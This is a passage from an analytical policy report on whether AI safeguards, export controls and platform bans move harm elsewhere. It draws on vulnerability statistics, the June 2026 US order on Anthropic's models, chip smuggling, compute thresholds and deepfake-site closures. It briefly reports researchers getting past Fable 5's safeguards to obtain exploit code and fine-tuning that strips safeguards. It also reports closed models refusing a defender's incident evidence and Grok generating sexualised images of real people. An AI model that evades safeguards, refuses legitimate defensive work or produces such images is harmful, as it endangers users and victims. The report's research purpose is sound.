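| Exploited flaws, Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | 1.7-fold at an annual rate |

Google's figures, from Greig (2026) in *Google*, are far lower than VulnCheck's, presumably because Google uses a narrower definition, but they also rise. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives VulnCheck's 2025 figure as 422, which would make the rise to 1,363 more than threefold. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 422 covers only flaws published during 2025, while the 1,363 may include older flaws that attackers began using in 2026.

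The exploited share is also a poor measure of danger. Published flaws increased partly because more organisations can now register them, which is why the website Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that some organisations had been filling in old records. If 20,000 of the 2026 entries existed only for these reasons, the exploited share of the rest would be about 1.75%, a quarter higher than before. Help Net Security also reported that the number of flaws needing urgent repair was flat, but at the time researchers expected only 66,000 flaws for the whole year.

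Most newly found flaws were already in the software, so finding them doesn't in itself make anyone less safe. But publishing a flaw or its fix shows attackers where to look, which puts users at risk until they install the fix. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and quickly build attacks on software that hasn't been updated. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An organisation that updates its software within a week may be safer than before, while one that takes three months is probably in more danger.

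The surge affects open-source projects most, according to Cornelißen. In November, VulnCheck published a review describing Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, as overwhelming maintainers. Yet VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 published flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies also search code with AI, and if maintainers can't keep up with them all, the bottleneck moves from finding flaws to fixing them.

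When the number of reports doubles, a backlog can grow more than twice as fast. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 60, its backlog grows by 40 a month. If AI doubles the reports to 200 and the maintainers work no faster, the backlog grows by 140 a month, 3.5 times as fast. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, so the extra work falls on people who may gain nothing from it.

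Some projects have changed their rules in response. Since October, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has accepted reports of minor flaws only in public, where more people can help to fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, but curl still handles serious flaws privately. More worryingly, Zorz (2026), in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not verified. This shortens their list of open findings without fixing any flaws.

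### Indicators outside the developer

Deploying organisations and software maintainers hold most of the records needed to track these movements. The data are most useful if collection starts before a new model or restriction is introduced.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed actions | Plant harmless requests that look dangerous among real ones, and count how many staff approve | Staff may learn to recognise the planted requests |
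| Unapproved use | Survey staff anonymously and compare the answers with network records | A fall in recorded use may mean that people have switched to their phones |
| Repair backlog | Track the age of serious unrepaired flaws and the share of users who have installed each repair | Closed reports may include flaws that nobody fixed |
| Who pays for losses | Divide each loss between the developer, the deploying organisation, insurers and victims | Settlements are often confidential, and some victims never learn that AI was involved |

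## Tracking movement between countries

A national AI law applies only to the firms and people its government can reach. A developer can move to a country with looser rules, or stop selling its product where the rules are strict. Users can sign up with a foreign service. Smugglers can carry export-controlled computer chips across borders. If a rule covers only models above a certain size, developers can build models just below that size. Countries also differ in which incidents companies must report, so harm that moves abroad can go unrecorded.

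A strict law can also make people in other countries safer. If running one version of a product is cheaper than running two, a firm may apply the strictest country's rule everywhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, because companies often do it with EU rules.

Suppose a firm has 100 million users and causes 10 harms per million users. A country with 20 million of those users orders the firm to halve that rate. A foreign rival causes 30 harms per million.

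| The firm's response | Harms at the firm | Extra harms at the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, so no change | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follows the rule in that country only | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Follows the rule everywhere | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Leaves, and its users there give up | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Leaves, and its users there all join the rival | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |

Total harm rises if the firm leaves and more than a third of its former users join the rival. Firms are less likely to leave a large market, so a large country has a better chance of spreading its rules than a small one.

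### The June order

In June 2026, an American restriction on foreigners took two AI models away from everyone, including Americans.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables them for all users |
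| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 16 July | The Chinese company Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and those for K3 come from Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* also dates the order from 12 to 30 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

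The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This was an extreme case of a firm applying one country's rule everywhere, and it may not happen again, because a company that could check nationality could cut off only foreign nationals.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, an attacker could have got this help from a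 Chinese model throughout the suspension.

The order led to a new safeguard, a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could also find those flaws, so the change may partly move the requests to another model in the same company.

### Whether users moved to Chinese models

An essay in Lawfare cited the events of those weeks as further proof that withholding models from rivals doesn't keep the US ahead. Forkast, a trade publication, wrote that businesses were "effectively routing around" American restrictions by using Chinese models.

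Nobody could have switched from Fable 5 to K3 during the suspension, because Moonshot announced K3 15 days after Fable 5 returned. Moonshot is also unlikely to have built K3 in response to an order issued only 34 days before the announcement. K3 could still have attracted customers who no longer trusted American companies to keep their models available.

The suspension may even have slowed K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total before the K3 announcement. If the accusation is true, the suspension removed more than half of the time Moonshot could have spent copying the model.

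The best public usage data come from OpenRouter, where Chinese models took the lead about six weeks before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens in the week of 7 to 13 September, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models. It was the 20th week in a row that Chinese models had led, so the run began in the week ending 3 May.

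The Chinese share hardly changed afterwards either. CodeSOTA had put it at 52% of leading vendors' traffic in April. Yicai's figures put it at 48% of all traffic in that September week and 53% in the week ending 22 November. These counts may classify models differently, which could hide a small shift.

A brief effect in June would also be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that total traffic rose 8.2% in the week to 22 November while Chinese models' traffic fell 6.7%. Their share therefore dropped from about 61% to 53%.

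Even a clear jump in June would have had other possible causes:

- **Growth.** OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Most models would have gained tokens without any order.
- **Price.** Fortune (2026) reported in June that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much.
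- **Another restriction.** The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported.

Users who lost Fable 5 could also switch to Anthropic's other models more easily than to a foreign service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that those models would stay available. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people had probably come to depend on it.

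Sharma cites a report that Moonshot's revenue from paid access tripled after K3's release. This is better evidence that Moonshot gained customers, but Fable 5 was available throughout that period, so the suspension was at most an indirect cause.

OpenRouter's figures also can't support Fedasiuk's statement that Chinese open models now account for most of the world's AI workloads. Google alone reported processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May, or roughly 700 trillion a week. That is more than five times the weekly traffic of all models on OpenRouter in mid-September.

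Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone, not only foreigners, so American users can't serve as a comparison group. The next best test is to compare customers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with similar customers who stayed on older Claude models. If both groups increased their use of Chinese models equally in late June, the suspension probably caused nobody to switch to them. OpenRouter may have the records to check this for its own customers.

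Hugging Face switched to an open Chinese model to help contain a break-in at the company in July. ComplexDiscovery reports that the leading American closed models had refused to process evidence of the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The American companies' own safeguards, rather than a national rule, caused the switch.

### Restriction without a supervised alternative

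Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions do most damage where people have no supervised way to use AI. Few countries can train or host advanced models. By one count that Gomes cites, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. If a foreign government or company cuts off access, people elsewhere may have little choice except a different foreign provider or a model they run privately. Gomes distinguishes three policies:

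| Policy | What Gomes expects |
|---|---|
| Restriction alone | Use moves to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled chips, where auditors see less |
| Restriction with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud | More use stays where auditors can see it, though people who want to avoid oversight still leave |
| Open weights with controls built into chips | Anyone can use the weights, while the chips verify or limit what they run |

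Gomes's evidence for displacement is mixed. The most direct is a smuggling case in which a network moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past American export controls. Because the smugglers were evading those controls, the case measures displacement, though only for one network.

The more than two million public models on Hugging Face show only that alternatives exist. Developers would have uploaded most of them even if there were no restrictions, and many are variants of the same few models. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 shows that a Chinese company could build a strong model despite the chip controls, but not that anyone moved to R1 because of a restriction. Gartner's survey on prohibited AI tools comes closer to showing that restrictions cause such movement, but it has no comparison group.

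None of this compares the first policy with the second, which is necessary to test Gomes's argument. A researcher could look for two similar countries that lost access to the same model, only one of which offered a monitored replacement. If Gomes is right, use of unmonitored services should grow more in the country without one. This is plausible, especially for ordinary businesses, which usually prefer a legal service that works.

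Displacement could also weaken the third policy. Someone who wanted to avoid controls built into new chips could use older chips, or buy from a manufacturer that left the controls out. Gomes accepts that older hardware is a problem during the transition. The policy would work best if nearly every maker of advanced chips took part.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The smugglers in the $160 million case operated between October 2024 and May 2025 and falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. To judge how far they undermined the controls, an analyst would have to compare that sum with what the buyers would have purchased legally:

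displacement rate = value of smuggled chips ÷ value of purchases the controls blocked

If the controls blocked $10 billion of purchases, for example, this network replaced 1.6% of them. If prosecutors caught only a tenth of all smuggling by value, smuggling as a whole replaced 16%. Neither rate would make the controls useless. The true rate is unknown, because nobody has a full record of smuggled sales or can observe the purchases that would have happened without the controls.

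A country can have much less computing power than it wants and still have enough for a few strong models, which helps explain why both sides of the argument over chip controls can point to real evidence. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, says they can "delay and degrade" China's ability to train advanced models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models, as companies adapt by using more efficient methods.

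Chips can also serve a restricted company without entering its country. ComplexDiscovery reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using export-restricted Nvidia GB300 chips through infrastructure in Thailand. If the accusation is true, those chips would not appear in Chinese customs records, and an investigator would need to know who rents the computers in Thai data centres.

Prosecutions are a slow and uneven indicator of chip smuggling. The smuggling in the $160 million case ended in May 2025, but the US Justice Department did not dismantle the network until December. Dating each case by when the chips moved would give a better trend than dating it by when prosecutors announced it. Even then, a rise in cases might reflect more investigators rather than more smuggling.

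### Models below the legal threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Its developer then has extra duties. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. A developer who wants to avoid the extra duties can therefore use slightly less data, often with little loss of ability.

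More efficient training has the same effect, even when no one intends to avoid the law. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 5.6 × 10^24, which the presumption wouldn't cover.

The law also covers some smaller models. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 use 10^23 operations as a rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose, and providers of general-purpose models have some duties of their own. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, but this depends on officials noticing that the model is dangerous. Rules for particular uses may apply to the finished product.

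Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training operations. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that threshold is 3 × 10^24 operations. Gomes cites UK AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Training once on 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 3 × 10^16 operations, about a hundred-millionth of the threshold. A more dangerous version of the model could therefore circulate without its modifier taking on a developer's duties.

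A US rule of January 2025 controlled exports of model weights but, according to the law firm King & Spalding, left out open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been above the EU's threshold and below the American one. The US government rescinded the rule that May.

An investigator can look for avoidance by counting how many models fall just below a threshold and how many fall just above it. If developers are shrinking models to escape the rule, there should be a cluster just below 10^25 training operations that wasn't there before the law, and a gap just above. Economists use the same method to find people who keep their income just under a tax threshold. The method will work poorly while few models are near the threshold and many developers don't disclose how many operations they use in training.

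### Where controls can still work

Nobody can take back published weights, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints, and only then. FDD proposes chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and the know-how for building models. These chokepoints matter most before a model exists, while its developer still needs something that another country can withhold.

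Controls on a closed model can also work as long as its developer keeps the weights private, but their legal basis is uncertain. The Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Tech Policy Press notes that the weights usually stay on American servers and only access crosses the border. If courts decided that providing access isn't an export, the US would need a different law to repeat the June order.

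Governments can still regulate companies that host a model for others after it has been published. Sharma reports that the US administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would affect many ordinary businesses, because large models need expensive computers that most businesses would rather rent, but it would do little about a criminal group with its own hardware. So far, Congress has restricted Chinese models only through the government's own purchasing, as with the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

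Governments could also act against distillation. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be technically unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and recommends sanctions on companies that distill models through large-scale fraud. Fedasiuk expects that ending such attacks would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because they also do their own serious research.

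Sharma cites reports that China is considering export controls on its companies' most advanced models. These controls could delay when people abroad get the next dangerous ability, but they wouldn't affect copies of model weights those people already have.

### Traffic and release dates

The most useful measure of movement between countries would be each provider's weekly traffic by the user's country, starting well before a restriction takes effect. An analyst could then compare a country that lost access to a model with a similar one that kept it. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network, so a fall in recorded use from the restricted country may be partly due to people who still use the model but appear to be in another country.

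Providers should report spending and users as well as tokens. According to another article in Fortune (2026), Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so a move by its customers to a cheap foreign model would be far more obvious in spending. OpenRouter reports that agents sent 79% of its tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier. A few companies with many agents could therefore change a country's share of tokens even if most users did not switch models.

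Release dates show whether firms are withholding products. For each model, an investigator can count the days between its first release anywhere and its release in the regulated country. If the delay grows after a new law, but not for similar products the law doesn't cover, the law is a likely cause. If a firm releases the model everywhere on the same day, it may be applying the strictest rule worldwide, or it may have turned on the required safeguards only in the regulated country. Testers can find out which by sending the same requests from several countries and comparing how often the model refuses.

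## Calculating how much of the risk moved

Suppose an image service adds a filter, and its yearly count of harms falls by 400 while a rival's rises by 300. If both counts would otherwise have stayed the same, three quarters of the harm moved to the rival. But the counts are unlikely to stay the same while AI use is growing. Criminologists have a simple calculation that allows for such growth and needs only six numbers.

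### The displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised the weighted displacement quotient to find out whether schemes against burglary had moved it to nearby areas. The quotient uses counts of harm from three places. R is the place with the new measure, D is the place harm may move to, and C is a comparison group. With b for before and a for after:

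quotient = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

Dividing by C removes the growth that all three places share. The first bracket then measures how much harm at D changed relative to C, and the second measures the same for R. If harm at R fell relative to C, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates a spillover benefit.

The quotient is a proportion. To find the number of harms prevented, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the total net effect:

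total net effect = [Rb × (Ca/Cb) − Ra] + [Db × (Ca/Cb) − Da]

Each bracket is the harm expected if harm in that place had grown at the same rate as in C, minus the harm that occurred. A positive total means the measure prevented harm overall. This formula needs counts rather than rates.

In the filter example, harms at R fell from 1,000 to 600 and harms at D rose from 400 to 700. Suppose harms at a group of similar services, C, rose by 20% over the same period.

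| | Before | After | Expected after, at C's growth | Difference from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, the service with the filter | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | −600 |
| D, the rival | 400 | 700 | 480 | +220 |
| C, the comparison group | 2,000 | 2,400 | | |

The filter therefore avoided 600 harms at R, and 220 moved to D, for a net gain of 380. The quotient is:

(700/2,400 − 400/2,000) ÷ (600/2,400 − 1,000/2,000) ≈ −0.37

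This equals −220 ÷ 600, so about 37 harms appeared at D for every 100 avoided at R. The raw counts had suggested 75.

Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, reproduce Bowers and Johnson's guide to reading the quotient, which in this report's terms is:

| Quotient | Meaning | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | The spillover benefit at D exceeds the fall at R | Falls |
| Between 0 and 1 | A spillover benefit smaller than the fall at R | Falls |
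| 0 | No displacement or spillover benefit | Falls |
| Between 0 and −1 | Partial displacement | Falls |
| −1 | Full displacement | Unchanged |
| Below −1 | More harm appears at D than R avoids | Rises |

The guide works only if harm at R fell relative to C. If R had risen to 1,500 and D to 780, each would be 300 above what C's growth predicts. The quotient would be +1, which looks like a large spillover benefit, although total harm was 600 higher than expected. An analyst should therefore check the change at R first.

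Differences in severity can also reverse the result. If each harm at D is three times as severe as one at R, the 220 displaced harms count as 660, and the net gain of 380 becomes a loss of 60. The net effect would be zero if each displaced harm were about 2.7 times as severe as one at R (600 ÷ 220).

### What can go wrong

The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs can be badly wrong. The same six numbers could hide any of these situations:

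| What really happened | Avoided at R | Moved elsewhere | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 600 | 220 | 380 |
| 200 of the harms at C had moved there from R | 500 | 460 | 40 |
| Another 400 harms moved to models nobody monitors | 600 | 620 | −20 |
| D began recording 70% of its harms instead of 50% | 600 | 20 | 580 |
| Harm at D would have grown by 60% anyway | 600 | 60 | 540 |

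In the second row, displacement inflates C's growth, which makes the filter look more effective, and the analyst also leaves the harm at C out of the total. An unaffected comparison group is hard to find online because users can switch to almost any service. Services in the comparison group may also copy the filter, which would make the original look less effective than it was. One way to avoid both problems is to compare, on the same services, the harm the filter targets with one it does not.

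No formula can reveal risk that moved somewhere the analyst did not measure. But the analyst can at least report how much uncounted harm would cancel the gain, which here is 380, and consider whether private use of open-weight models could plausibly cause that much.

Changes in reporting are easier to check. In the fourth row, D would have recorded only 500 harms at its old reporting rate, 20 more than expected. Sending the same test requests to both services before and after the filter would help separate a real change from better record-keeping.

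When this calculation is applied to AI, the most common problem is probably that D and C grow at different rates. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) links a drastic increase in deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai in August 2024 to the release that month of Flux, an open image model that people could customise cheaply. If a deepfake site had closed that August, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the closure look like the cause of the increase. Counts from several earlier periods would show whether D was already growing faster than C.

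Bowers and Johnson also warned about how long displacement lasts. For AI, a result measured after three months may not hold after a year, because a new open-weight model can give blocked users an alternative.

### Allowing for chance

Counts of harm go up and down by chance, and the quotient has no reliable standard error, the usual measure of how large such chance variation is. When the fall at R is close to zero, the quotient divides by almost nothing and can take any value. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, solved this by subtracting instead of dividing. Their method needs a second comparison group, so that R and D each have their own:

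weighted difference = (change at R − change at R's comparison) + (change at D − change at D's comparison)

standard error = √(sum of all eight counts)

A negative result means that harm fell. If harm had not changed, a result more than about two standard errors from zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

Wheeler and Ratcliffe illustrate the method with a scheme to reduce crime in rented housing in Lancashire, England. They invented the figures for the fourth area. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the area where they might have moved. The weighted difference is −118, with a standard error of about 40, so the scheme probably prevented between 40 and 196 crimes. The quotient for the same data is about +0.26, which suggests a spillover benefit, but this could easily be due to chance because the second half of the weighted difference is only −11, with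 a standard error of 25.

The comparison groups need counts of a similar size to the places they match. In the filter example, C is twice the size of R. Subtracting its rise of 400 from R's fall of 400 would credit the filter with avoiding 800 harms instead of 600. Suppose the analyst instead finds one comparison group that rose from 1,000 to 1,200 and another that rose from 400 to 480:

weighted difference = (−400 − 200) + (300 − 80) = −380

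standard error = √5,780 ≈ 76

The filter then prevented 380 harms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 230 to 530.

Weighting harms by severity makes the answer less certain. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) multiplies each difference by its weight and each variance (the square of the standard error) by the weight squared. If harms at D have a weight of three, the result is a net loss of 60 with a standard error of about 147. The data would be consistent with anything from a gain of about 230 to a loss of about 350, so the analyst could not tell whether the filter had helped.

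Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that harms occur independently. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied sexualised images of real people that Grok made on X. Nine users accounted for 20.3% of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each. If one such user stops for a while, the count can drop by dozens even if nothing else has changed.

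Small counts are a bigger obstacle. Wheeler and Ratcliffe calculate that if there were around 100 harms in each place and period, a measure would have to prevent about 57 to provide strong evidence that it worked. The AI Incident Database contained 13 deepfake investment scams for 2024 and 21 for 2025. If all four places had counts of about that size, even a measure that eliminated every scam at R would not produce a statistically significant result, so the lack of one would not show that the measure had failed.

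### When another method is better

Wheeler explains in *New paper* that the weighted difference is the sum of two difference-in-differences estimates. A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in a treated place minus the change in an untreated one. With only one count before and one after, nobody can check whether the two places were following the same trend beforehand. Weekly or monthly counts make that check possible, so an analyst who has them should use a fuller method.

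| Data available | Method | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One count before and one after, with similar comparison groups | Weighted displacement difference | The places were already on different trends |
| Many counts, and an untreated place with the same earlier trend | Difference-in-differences | Another event affects only one of the places |
| Many counts, and several untreated places that match poorly on their own | Synthetic control, which combines them into one better match | The match breaks down later for other reasons |
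| Many counts, but no untreated place | Interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward | Anything else that happens at the same time |

Interrupted time series suits a safeguard that a company switches on worldwide on a single day. The analyst has to project the right kind of trend. If harm was doubling every year and had gone from 100 to 200, a straight line would predict 300 the next year, but continued doubling would give 400. A safeguard with no effect would then appear to have caused 100 harms.

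Wheeler prefers a randomised experiment to any of these methods where one is possible.

### What reviews of crime prevention found

Evaluations of crime prevention have rarely found that crime simply moves. In a 1993 review of 33 studies, John Eck found signs of substantial displacement in only 9%. Guerette and Bowers's later review covered 102 evaluations and found displacement and spillover benefits about equally often. They had enough data to calculate the quotient for 13 of them. Where displacement occurred, it was only partial, and a spillover benefit was slightly more likely than displacement.

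Reviews of police operations have reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues combined 16 evaluations in 2011 and found that spillover benefits were at least as likely as displacement. In 2012, Braga and colleagues found a small but statistically significant spillover benefit across 13 studies of policing at crime hot spots. Some evaluations appear in more than one review, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews shared no studies.

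Most of these studies also looked only at neighbouring streets. In Guerette and Bowers's review, about 5% of studies checked whether crime had moved to another time, and 14% of the tests checked whether it had moved to other targets. The studies could therefore have missed crime that moved across the city or changed form.

Ratcliffe and Breen describe Eck's explanation for the low rates, "familiarity decay", which means that offenders are less likely to move to places, times and targets they don't know. After a police crackdown in Jersey City, researchers interviewed people involved in prostitution and drug dealing and found that many resisted starting again somewhere else.

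This explanation is weaker for software, partly because switching is so easy. Another reason is that one person who copies an image model to a new site can supply everyone who used the old one, whereas each burglar stopped by police has to move individually.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found such copying at CivArchive, a site that indexes image models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. They traced 3,820 archived model files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Because the files are so concentrated, Hugging Face could remove them all by acting on 942 repositories.

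The crime findings may apply better to harms that depend on trust. A fraudster who loses an established seller account has to rebuild a reputation, much as a dealer has to find new customers.

### What happened after real closures and bans

Three recent events provided a test of whether people who make harmful images move elsewhere when a site or company acts against them. None of the studies of these events measured activity both where people left and where they went against a comparison group, so none provides the numbers needed to calculate a displacement quotient.

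| Event | Harm where the measure applied | Harm at the destination | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepfakes closes soon after a US bill passes, 2025 | Not measured | Posts on three other forums | Other pornography on those forums |
| Civitai tightens its rules, April 2025 | New models, not harm | Copied models, not harm | None |
| Grok's image limits on X, January 2026 | Measured only afterwards | Not measured | None |

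The MrDeepfakes study has the strongest design. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used weekly counts from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they built a synthetic control from sections for other kinds of pornography, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the bill passed the House of Representatives on 28 April. They then repeated the calculation, treating each of the other sections as the affected one, to see how unusual the deepfake section's result was.

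| Section | Average change in posts per week | Rank among the sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It ranked first of 10, which would happen by chance 10% of the time, and 4chan had been offline from 14 to 25 April. But the 4chan section is clearly relevant, because 86.1% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for deepfake pornography, mostly of private individuals.

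These results are good evidence that the law and the closure did not suppress deepfakes on the forums, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, when a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not separate the effects of the two laws. In addition, the comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so better or cheaper AI tools would have increased posts only in the deepfake sections.

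The size of the increase also suggests another cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A's increase alone was more than five times that. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, its users can't account for most of the rise.

Posts are also only part of the harm. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that in November 2023 the site hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. If the closure made those videos harder to find, it may have spared some victims further harm even while posting grew elsewhere. Nobody has published a count of views on the sites where posting grew.

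An older case from outside AI comes closer to measuring harm directly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a study of two large sex-advertising sites that shut down in 2018, shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and advertisements and visits increased within months at offshore sites beyond the reach of US law.

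Civitai's rule change led to more copying than movement. The site tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive. Going by Wang and colleagues' figures, this batch made up nearly half of all the harmful models added that month to the eight sites they studied. Yet the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Dividing the increase elsewhere by the fall on Civitai would be meaningless here, because almost nothing had left Civitai.

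By May 2026, CivArchive listed 997 models that Civitai had removed. This count doesn't show what share of removals failed, because a removed model with no surviving copy would not appear in the archive. Wang and colleagues also define harm broadly, as any service that at least one major model-sharing site prohibits or restricts. Many of their 23,947 models imitate copyrighted characters, and only 935 imitate real people.

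*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 models of real people on Civitai before the site banned them. About 5,000 of these, or roughly 15%, are known to have turned up on Hugging Face. But the most popular models may have been the most likely to move, and people can make more images with one popular model than with thousands of neglected ones.

The Grok study shows how much abuse remained after X's limits. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged possible cases and a person checked them. About 3% of the 50,041 contained a sexualised image that the user had requested of a real person, usually someone else. AI Forensics' earlier figures counted people in minimal attire, whether or not anyone had asked for it, so subtracting one result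 from the other would not give the effect of the limits. The Grok study also covers only public posts on X, so it would miss anyone who had switched to Grok's own website.

Research on bans from ordinary social media has produced mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which bans reduced activity and toxicity on the original platform, and others in which users continued elsewhere, often in less visible places. In the study of r/The_Donald, which also measured activity on the site users moved to, that site had less than half as many posts as the original subreddit.

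No public study appears to have done the same for people banned from an AI service. Grok would be a good place to start, because 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases Fontana and colleagues found. If X suspended all of them on one day, it could count similar requests from new accounts over the following weeks, and xAI could check for the same people on Grok's website. Finding those who had moved to another company's tool would also require that company's records.

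## Choosing indicators and reading them together

To calculate how much harm moved, investigators need counts from the places people left and the places they went. They rarely have both, but they can still track a few indicators for each route.

| Route | Indicator | Who holds the data | Possible updates | Sign of displacement | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | Capability lag (early) | Government and independent testers | At each major release | The lag shortens while closed models refuse more | Whether anyone switches |
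| Between models | Banned groups that reappear elsewhere (early) | AI companies, if they pool records | Monthly | Banned groups reappear more often than similar groups that nobody banned | Private use of open-weight models |
| Between firms | Average safety score, weighted by each firm's share of use (early) | Testers and analytics firms | Quarterly | The average falls although no firm's score does | Why users moved |
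| Onto users and deploying organisations | Planted dangerous requests that staff approve (early) | Deploying organisations | Monthly | Approvals rise after the model improves | Organisations that run no checks |
| Onto users and deploying organisations | Errors that reach customers (late) | Deploying organisations and insurers | Quarterly | The count stays level while the model's error rate falls | Errors nobody notices |
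| Between countries | Traffic by the user's country (early) | Providers and model marketplaces | Weekly | Use of foreign services grows more than in a similar country without the restriction | Hidden locations and private use |
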